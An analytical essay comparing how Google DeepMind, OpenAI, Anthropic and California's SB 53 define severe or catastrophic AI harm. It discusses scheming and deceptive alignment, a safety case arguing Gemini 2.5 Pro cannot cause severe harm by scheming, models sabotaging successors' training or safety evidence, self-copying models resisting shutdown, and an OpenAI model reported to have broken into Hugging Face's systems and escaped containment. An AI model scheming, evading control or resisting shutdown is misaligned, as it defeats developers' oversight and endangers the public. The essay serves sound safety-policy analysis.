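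### Frequency at one end, size at the other

DeepMind's spectrum uses different scales for its two ends, defining the lower end by how often a harm happens and the upper end by its size and permanence. Frequency and size are separate properties, so a harm can fall into any of four combinations of frequent or rare and large or small.

| | Happens regularly | Rare or unprecedented |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A fatal car crash | A new type of accident that kills one person |
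| **Large** | Worldwide losses from cybercrime | Human extinction |

DeepMind's two examples, the fatal crash and extinction, are easy to classify. The new type of accident, which kills one person, is fairly easy too. The lower end doesn't exclude it, because it doesn't happen regularly, but it still isn't severe harm, because one death does not significantly harm humanity.

Harms that are both large and regular are more awkward for this definition. By the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, cybercrime costs the world $1 billion about every 18 hours. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Both happen regularly, so neither counts as severe. Shah and colleagues could reply that they are writing about incidents, and that each crime or crash is a separate, small incident. That reply works for totals made up of small events, but not when the single events are large.

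If people began using AI to make pathogens, and an epidemic killed 100,000 people every two years, almost anyone would call the first epidemic severe. By the fifth, half a million people would have died, but the harm would be happening regularly, so on a literal reading it would no longer count as severe. A developer who followed the wording could then go back to observing and mitigating.

Shah and colleagues surely don't intend this. They probably use frequency as a sign that society can live with a harm and has had the chance to study it, and for car crashes the sign is reliable. But a recurring harm only gives people the opportunity to learn. They may still find the harm they suffer while learning unacceptable, so the definition would work better if it referred directly to whether people accept the harm.

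Regularity also depends on how broadly someone describes the event. Shah and colleagues mention that a single person can use a car as a weapon today and may be able to use a whole fleet in future. A fleet attack could count as a familiar kind of vehicle attack or as something without precedent. Wars raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. On Richardson's list, wars of about a million deaths occurred roughly once every 19 years. A historian might well call that regular, but few people would deny that such a war was severe.

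At the upper end, "permanently destroy humanity" sounds like extinction alone, which is narrower than Ord's definition. Shah and colleagues cite Ord, so they may have meant the phrase as shorthand for his whole definition. But the difference matters for the risk that concerns them most, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system knowingly pursues a goal its developers don't want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. People could lose control of their future this way and still be alive. That could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but on the narrower reading it belongs to the undecided middle.

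### A safety case for an undefined harm

The gap began to matter in practice when the company made a safety claim about a particular model. In a 2025 safety case, published in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions).

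A year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside the company. The six reviewers, who had experience in safety engineering and AI, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. As they describe it, the safety case has two steps:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to find out about its own circumstances and use what it learns.
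2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. The second step is supported mainly by tests of the model. The first depends on what counts as severe harm, because smaller harms generally take less stealth. A model could probably delete one user's files without hiding much, but it would have to hide a lot to take over a company. Lowering the threshold for severe harm therefore adds ways to reach it and makes the first step harder to defend.

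Phuong and colleagues did not say where the threshold was. Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case mentioned persuasion, cyberattacks and models that spread copies of themselves, but gave no amounts. They contrasted this with medicine, where they would expect a safety case to specify patient outcomes, and with the car industry, which has scales for injury severity. They also could not find a reason for covering only severe harm. When they turned to Shah and colleagues for a definition, they found the passage that leaves the question to society. They concluded that outsiders cannot review a safety claim unless the claimed property is fully defined.

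To continue, they chose their own harm threshold, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British government security scale. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The death threshold is not quite settled, because their main text gives it as "100–1000", which reads more like a band on a scale than a threshold.

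How much the missing definition matters depends partly on what the safety case was for. A research paper testing a new form of argument can reasonably define a term loosely, but a company that uses the same argument to justify a release should say what harm it is ruling out. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research, though the official description of the model cites it.

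### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett and colleagues tested the first step against two software failures. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues put the damage at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, citing a report that the outage could cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

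Phuong and colleagues supported the first step with an analogy to companies, which have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them or taking them over. They argued that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues answer that nobody needed exceptional skill at concealment in either of the two failures. In each case, someone with access to an important system made one bad change, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

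Whether this refutes the analogy depends on the harm threshold.

| Threshold for severe harm | CrowdStrike | Knight Capital | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Severe | Severe | Two |
| $1 billion, as Barrett and colleagues chose | Severe | Not severe | One |
| $100 billion | Almost certainly not severe | Not severe | None |

Barrett and colleagues present both failures as especially clear cases of severe harm, but only CrowdStrike meets their threshold. Knight Capital's loss falls well short even after adjusting for inflation. Knight Capital is also a doubtful example because it lost the $460 million by trading at bad prices, so most of the money went to the people on the other side of the trades. The CrowdStrike outage stopped people from working, and no one gained from the lost hours. A threshold in dollars should therefore specify whose losses count.

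A defender of the safety case could object that both failures were accidents, while scheming is deliberate. This difference matters somewhat, because colleagues who suspect sabotage will look harder. But software controls mostly check the change itself rather than the motive behind it. If they let through a harmful mistake, they might let through the same change from a saboteur, provided it looked like a mistake. One counter-example is enough to show that severe harm doesn't always require great stealth, so the objection to the first step holds even without Knight Capital, as long as $1 billion is a reasonable threshold.

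DeepMind's choice of research topics depends on the threshold as well. Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into four areas:

- misuse, in which a user sets out to do harm
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions
- mistakes, in which the system doesn't know that its output will do harm
- structural risks, which arise from many people, organizations and systems acting together

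Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't supply. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely" and should work about as well for AI. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is partly because severe harm is "a very high bar".

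The case for setting AI mistakes aside looks weak if the bar is $1 billion, because people have caused that much harm by accident within the last few years, as in the CrowdStrike outage. It looks weaker still now that AI agents write and install a large share of the world's software. The case is much stronger if the bar is $100 billion. Shah and colleagues probably mean something nearer the higher figure, since it would be odd to describe a day of crashed computers as a significant harm to humanity. If so, DeepMind and its reviewers were using the same two words for harms that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

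### Legitimacy and testability

DeepMind has good reasons for not wanting to set the threshold itself. A company that sells AI benefits from a high threshold, because fewer of its models would then need expensive safeguards. Most of the people who would suffer the harm have no say in what the company does. A threshold set by a leading developer might also become the industry standard before any parliament had debated it.

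Barrett and colleagues accept that society has reached no consensus on severe harm, and they think the company must therefore say how much harm its safety case covers. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can state how much harm it has ruled out without deciding how much is acceptable. An engineer can similarly certify that a bridge will carry 40-tonne trucks without deciding which trucks the law should allow on it. The authorities can then check her figure and compare it with the traffic they expect. Phuong and colleagues could likewise have claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of killing 100 people through scheming, and left others to judge whether that was reassuring enough.

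Even when the threshold is unstated, Google's staff rather than society decide how much harm counts as severe, because they have to judge whether each new model could contribute to it. By 2026, laws including New York's had begun to set thresholds, and DeepMind could have adopted one of them to avoid the charge of inventing its own.

The reviewers have the stronger argument on this question, though their threshold is open to criticism too. They assembled it from two documents written for other purposes, and they say little about why it suits a safety case for AI. But because they wrote it down, readers can see that Knight Capital falls below it and discount that example, which would be impossible with a claim about "severe harm" that gave no amount.

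### "Severe scale" in practice

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies the term "severe harm", which it does not define. The company's framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

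To apply this definition, the company's staff drew up scenarios and estimated the harm in each from published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgment. They describe the estimates as highly uncertain, because there is little historical data, but useful for ranking the scenarios. They don't publish a threshold for severe scale.

Without that amount, outsiders can't properly check the results. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the company's early-warning threshold for these weapons, and at first the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level as well. The company then revised its method to focus more directly on the extra harm a model might do in the real world, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the early-warning threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions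 and showed no significant change on another, which covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The new method may well be better, since answering biology questions is very different from making a weapon, and the company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. But readers can't tell whether the danger fell or the standard changed without knowing how much harm the company now has in mind.

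For cyberattacks, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. With experts, it estimated what each stage of an attack had cost the attackers and how far AI could lower that cost. Because these attacks really happened, they make it clearer what the company considers serious. But they fit poorly with the lower end of the 2025 definition, because more than ten attacks in 15 years is more than one every 18 months on average, which might count as regular.

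The company's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous, because "severe" could describe either the total expected harm a model adds or the harm from a single incident. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1 to 6 percent, and another leads to 1,000 extra attacks a year costing $2 million each. The first adds $500 million a year in expected harm and the second adds $2 billion. If severe means $1 billion of added expected harm, only the second model qualifies. If it means that a single incident could cost $1 billion, as in the reviewers' definition, only the first does.

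A figure would be much harder to give for some of the other dangers. The harms the company lists from manipulation include psychological damage and the weakening of democracy, which have no obvious price or death toll. It says the scenarios for AI that speeds up AI research are too abstract and new to model numerically, so it set the critical levels for that danger by overall judgment. These are fair reasons not to use one number for everything, but they don't apply to a biological weapons attack, whose deaths can be counted.

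### A second tier for "significant" harm

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, adds a lower set of capability thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. They mark the point where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), an announcement which the company updated for the new version, gives their purpose as spotting "less extreme risks sooner".

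The critical levels cover five abilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, manipulating people, accelerating AI research, and automating it. One of the two tracked levels covers the same four types of weapon, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, the abilities at issue in the safety case. The tier a model reaches determines what Google has to do.

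| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Early-warning threshold below the level | No | Yes |
| Review of the remaining risk before public release | Yes | Yes, with a safety case |
| Protection of the model's weights | Whatever Google judges adequate | A recommended security level |
| Telling governments | No stated aim | Google aims to, if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated |

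The word "severe" therefore determines whether Google must produce a safety case and whether it aims to warn a government. Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add less danger. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

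Version 3.1 also adds the framework's first glossary, which defines both kinds of capability level, the early-warning thresholds and several types of assessment, but not significant or severe harm. The new term "significant harm" adds some confusion, because Shah and colleagues (2025) defined severe harm as harm that would *significantly* harm humanity, and the framework now uses "significant" for harm that is not severe.

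*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the lower tier because it makes the company deal with risks before they become severe, and recommends that other developers consider something similar. But it criticizes the two levels for weapons because they differ only in referring to "significant" or "severe" harm, and the framework doesn't explain how to tell these apart in practice. This criticism is fair. If an evaluator concluded that a model could help someone kill 300 people with a nerve agent, nothing in the framework would indicate which level the model had reached, or whether Google had to produce a safety case.

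The other tracked level is defined without reference to an amount of harm. A model reaches it when its stealth and situational awareness are good enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The GovAI post calls this wording notably vague and says this is arguably the most important of the new levels to get right. Its place in the lower tier is also surprising, since a system that undermines human control is what Shah and colleagues feared most. The placement does fit the safety case, because the tracked level requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight, while the safety case argues that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans. If CrowdStrike shows that severe harm can happen with much less, a model at the tracked level might already be capable of it.

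The new tier partly addresses one of the reviewers' complaints. Barrett and colleagues, who worked from version 3.0 and finished their paper ten days after 3.1 came out, had asked why DeepMind offered no assurance about harms below severe. Version 3.1 adds a formal assessment at that lower level for two kinds of danger. It also adds explicit rules for accepting or rejecting misalignment risk, for which version 3.0 had only illustrative thresholds. These rules still depend on the company's judgment of what is acceptable.

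The company has continued to use both tiers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, version 3.1 was still the newest on its list in late September 2026. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the new model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control. For cyberattacks and manipulation it used only the critical levels, because the framework has no lower tier for them. If severe harm begins at $1 billion, a model could therefore help criminals carry out attacks costing $460 million each, as much as Knight Capital lost, without reaching any cyber threshold in the framework.

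## OpenAI and Anthropic: how two companies define catastrophe

OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, gives figures for the harm it most wants to prevent. It has two sets, one for its own rules and one for regulators, that differ at least 20-fold in deaths and 100-fold in dollars. Anthropic describes the worst harms in words and covers the legal figures in separate documents.

### OpenAI's own threshold

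OpenAI published its first rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023. A footnote defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and added that this included existential risk. The dollar figure was rough but usable, while "many individuals" could have meant 20 people or 20 million. The head of the team responsible seemed relaxed about this, describing the subject of his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* as anything "merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you".

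Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific. It now uses the term "severe harm", defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety measures also deal with smaller harms.

The new definition doesn't mention existential risk. Extinction still counts, since it would kill far more than thousands of people. But if OpenAI meant existential risk in Ord's sense, the 2023 footnote also covered a permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed few people and kept the economy running. The 2025 wording doesn't seem to cover such a dictatorship.

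### Five conditions for tracking a danger

Severity alone doesn't bring a danger under the strict rules. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing for it and preparing safeguards, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the capability that matters.
- Severe: the harm could reach the size given in the definition.
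- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three capabilities met all five in April 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

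OpenAI's "net new" criterion serves a similar purpose to Google DeepMind's rule that regular harms aren't severe, but it works better because it compares the outcome with what people could do in 2021. The fifth AI-assisted epidemic in ten years would therefore count as new, just as the first would.

The last criterion resembles Ord's permanence, which requires that humanity could never recover its potential, but it is much easier to meet. OpenAI requires only that the damage be immediate or that no one could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

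| Imagined outcome | Immediate | No feasible remedy | Meets OpenAI's last criterion | Existential catastrophe in Ord's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack kills 5,000 people in a day, and the systems are working again within a month | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An engineered virus with no vaccine kills two million people over a year | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Propaganda distorts elections for years, until voters and courts respond | No | No | No | No |
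| Propaganda slowly leads to a permanent worldwide dictatorship | No | Only in the late stages | Unclear | Yes |

The last case is unclear because the result depends on when someone applies the test. An established dictatorship might be impossible to remove, but people could have stopped it while it was forming. At that earlier stage, when precautions would have helped, an analyst might have classed the harm as remediable.

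In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The highest risk level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. Most political manipulation probably would not cause thousands of deaths. But control over nation-states is closer to Ord's unrecoverable dystopia than almost any cyberattack is, and the new criteria exclude it.

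The requirement that a danger be measurable also excludes some grave ones. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. The same list includes models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, a danger that OpenAI considered too poorly understood to track. These are sensible reasons for not running a test that would prove little, but they mean that the dangers OpenAI tracks may not be the worst ones.

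### High and Critical capabilities

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, such as by helping someone with basic training make a known pathogen. A Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent, such as by helping an expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI thinks the new pathogen could cause millions of deaths, about a thousand times the minimum for severe harm, but it formally distinguishes the two levels by whether the route is new, not by the size of the harm.

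A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. In the Critical case, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Another, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that dropping the Low and Medium levels from 2023 was a loss, because they had helped readers think about how dangerous a model was even when no rule depended on the level.

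An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The definition therefore gives a size for the harm but no acceptable probability, and what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold requires both.

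### A lower threshold for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its obligations under California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The figures follow the California law.

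| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Must the harm come from one incident? | No | Yes |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
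| Main consequence | Safeguards before release for High capabilities, and during development for Critical ones | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable, with a written justification; reports to authorities where the law requires them |

The company's own threshold for deaths is 20 times the legal one if "thousands" begins at 1,000, and 40 times if it begins at 2,000. Its dollar threshold is at least 100 times the legal one. A nerve-agent attack that killed 300 people would be far above the threshold in the 2026 document and well below the one in the 2025 document. A repeat of the CrowdStrike outage, at a cost of $2 billion or more, would also fall between the two thresholds.

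OpenAI's own 2025 threshold isn't higher than the 2026 one in every respect, however. A chemical release that killed 40 people and gravely injured 3,000 would be severe by the 2025 definition, but would not reach the 50 deaths named in 2026. A thousand separate cyberattacks costing $500 million each would do $500 billion of damage without any reaching $1 billion. OpenAI could still choose to cover such cases in the 2026 document, because the document introduces its figures with "including".

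OpenAI acknowledges the difference, explaining that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk in its own way because it reflects the company's evolving practice and is meant to advance the science. OpenAI's announcement (2026) adds that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A company can reasonably have both a legal minimum and a separate list of priorities. But the older document doesn't go beyond the law in the size of harm it covers, and OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" in both documents. Readers who see a statement that a model poses little risk of severe harm therefore need to know which document it refers to.

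Because of the law, the four dangers in the 2026 document also include harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had previously dropped. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no capability levels for it, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

### Different harms, the same capabilities

A 20-fold difference in deaths should affect which models need safeguards, since weaker models can help with smaller attacks. Yet OpenAI uses almost the same capability thresholds in both documents. In 2026, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold from 2025 nearly word for word, and the third tier is the Critical threshold. The tiers for cyberattacks are also very similar to the 2025 thresholds.

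An innocent explanation is that the same ability could be the right thing to test for at either harm threshold. A known chemical agent, for example, might kill 50 people or 5,000 depending on the crowd and the weather. This is less convincing for cyberattacks, where $1 billion of damage probably takes much less skill than $100 billion. It seems more likely that OpenAI's staff drew the lines by judging which abilities were worrying, with little influence from the harm figures.

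The history of the Critical threshold for cyberattacks supports the same conclusion. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 definition required this only in many well-protected, critical systems. This made the threshold easier to reach, although the amount of economic damage in the definition stayed the same.

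The harm figures could still matter when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with all its safeguards still has a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a cyberattack costing over $1 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of causing one costing over $100 billion. A company that accepted up to a 1 percent yearly chance of severe harm would have to hold the model back if it set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, but could release it if the threshold were $100 billion. OpenAI doesn't give an acceptable probability in either framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold would change its decision.

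### The first Critical model

OpenAI first applied its top level, Critical, in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

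The decision depended on whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Nobody had to predict whether an attack would cost $100 billion, so the company could act before any damage occurred.

The promised halt was only partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release, but some training of Astra continued under the new security requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got this far. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on August 18, so it was writing the Critical standard at about the same time as it applied it.

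Another unreleased OpenAI model also prompted the rewrite by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was probably far below either of OpenAI's harm thresholds, but the model had escaped the controls meant to contain it, which was a good reason to change the rules. A definition based on deaths and financial losses does not cover a near miss like this.

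### Anthropic's move from examples to plain meaning

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, amounts similar to OpenAI's. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

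Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean, broadly, the gravest harm that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. The footnote is the same in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

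The ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" is too imprecise for this purpose, as Grey and Segerie use the word quite differently from California. Anthropic's two examples show that the company means harms near the top of the scale, but not where the category begins.

The policy refers readers to separate compliance frameworks for the legal definition, which cover laws such as California's. The law sets the figures there, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, has to use a threshold of about 50 people or $1 billion as well as its own. The gap between the two thresholds is larger than at OpenAI, but nobody can calculate it because Anthropic's own threshold is not a number.

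Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone, but it does promise to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

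Another reason for the rewrite was that the old thresholds had become hard to apply. On February 10, two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Version 3 calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed list of controls.

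These are serious arguments for changing what the company promises to do, but they don't explain why the definition had to become less specific. A company can decline to pause alone and still write down how many deaths it regards as a catastrophe. Anthropic says it wants the policy to concentrate on the risks it considers most important, without expanding to cover every legal obligation. That is a reason not to adopt California's figures, but the company could have kept its old ones.

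### Covid as a measure of harm

The policy does give one usable measure of size, a comparison with Covid. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as Covid. Since version 3.3, which took effect in May 2026, it has covered weapons whose consequences could be as bad as Covid's or worse. Ord puts Covid's death toll at more than 25 million, which is at least 25,000 times OpenAI's "thousands" if that is read as 1,000, the lowest reading.

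The change lowered the amount of harm needed, but the threshold as a whole may not be easier to reach, because Anthropic also rewrote the description of the capability. Previously, a model had to be able to significantly help an attacker such as a moderately funded team with expert support. Now it must be able to replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said it did this to more closely follow the threat that concerned it.

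Covid also helps clarify the footnote. The pandemic was not an existential risk by Ord's account, so if Anthropic regards a disaster of that size as catastrophic, "fundamental destabilization" must include a shock that the world's main institutions survived. A lower threshold in the same policy, for known chemical and biological weapons, is harder to reconcile with the footnote because it refers to "catastrophic damages" without any comparison. Few chemical attacks could destabilize global systems, let alone threaten humanity's existence, so the company's staff probably apply a broader meaning there than the footnote suggests.

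### What Anthropic means by low risk

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers, the evidence and the safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. In its 2026 report, the company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

Under the policy, this assessment concerns sabotage by an AI system that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model that does much of the research inside an AI company might secretly change how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The sabotage need not cause any immediate deaths. This is close to Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, with a global catastrophe in place of an existential one.

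The policy doesn't quantify any of its important terms. For example, it doesn't specify whether raising the chance of a later catastrophe by one percentage point is "substantial". If sabotage did this, it would add 250,000 expected deaths for a catastrophe that killed as many people as Covid, and 8.2 million for one that killed a tenth of humanity.

"Irreversibly" also has an unusual meaning here. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage nobody noticed, since people could otherwise correct it. So a model that deliberately caused another CrowdStrike outage by releasing a faulty update would probably fall outside this category, because everyone would notice within hours and the odds of a later global catastrophe would hardly change. The damage could still exceed $1 billion, enough to meet California's definition. A low rating in the Risk Report therefore doesn't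 mean harm of this size is unlikely.

A low rating may also be short-lived. Under Anthropic's standard, the case that a model won't commit such sabotage may at first depend heavily on the limits of its abilities. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks an ability, a successor that has that ability may not be safe.

METR's criticisms are mostly about likelihood, so a figure for severity would not have addressed them. But they limit how long anyone can rely on the rating, because if a model is safe mainly because it lacks an ability, a successor that has the ability may not be safe.

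### Numbers and words

A few imagined cases show how much an outsider can work out from each definition.

| Imagined harm | OpenAI's 2025 definition | OpenAI's 2026 definition | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent kills 300 people | Not severe | Covered | Unclear |
| A software failure costs $2 billion | Not severe | Covered | Probably not catastrophic |
| A new engineered virus is as deadly as Covid | Severe | Covered | Catastrophic |
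| A permanent worldwide dictatorship kills few people | Unclear | Unclear | Catastrophic, as an existential threat |

With the numbers, readers can clearly decide the first three cases, compare companies, and notice when a company changes its standard. They can see that the standards in OpenAI's two documents are far apart, and ask why the capability thresholds are nearly the same. With Anthropic, readers can't tell whether the new wording raised the standard, or by how much.

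Anthropic's wording handles the dictatorship case better. A threshold in deaths and dollars misses harms that are mainly losses of freedom or prospects, including some of the outcomes Ord considers worst. Anthropic's wording is also harder to evade on a technicality. A company that relied on a limit of 50 deaths might argue that an attack likely to kill 45 was outside its rules. Anthropic's phrase "the most severe potential harms" leaves less room for that argument, although it is more open to most other kinds of dispute.

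A policy could combine the two approaches by counting any harm above a stated number of deaths or dollars and also naming the permanent losses that those figures miss. Anthropic's comparison with Covid is a promising way to set the scale of harm, because people know roughly how many deaths Covid caused and how it affected economies and daily life, and no single unit captures all three. The comparison would be more useful if Anthropic applied it to every danger in the policy and added a smaller disaster to mark the lower end of the scale.

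Even with a perfect definition of harm, the companies would still estimate the probabilities, design most of the tests and decide how much risk to accept. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, give final approval to each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both companies can also rewrite their own definitions, and have done so since 2023, but only legislators can change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

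## Fifty casualties or a billion dollars: thresholds in law

California set a threshold of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The two figures are now the closest thing American law has to a standard harm threshold. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk, OpenAI has used the figures in its framework for regulators, and Anthropic has put them in a draft federal bill.

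### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

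- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Every condition excludes something.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A frontier model | Any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however dangerous |
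| A foreseeable risk | Dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected |
| A material risk | Remote chances |
| A material contribution | Harm in which the model played only a minor part |
| More than 50 people | An attack that kills 50 |
| More than $1 billion in property | A theft of $900 million |
| A single incident | A hundred separate thefts of $50 million each |
| One of the three behaviours | Election manipulation, and most accidents |
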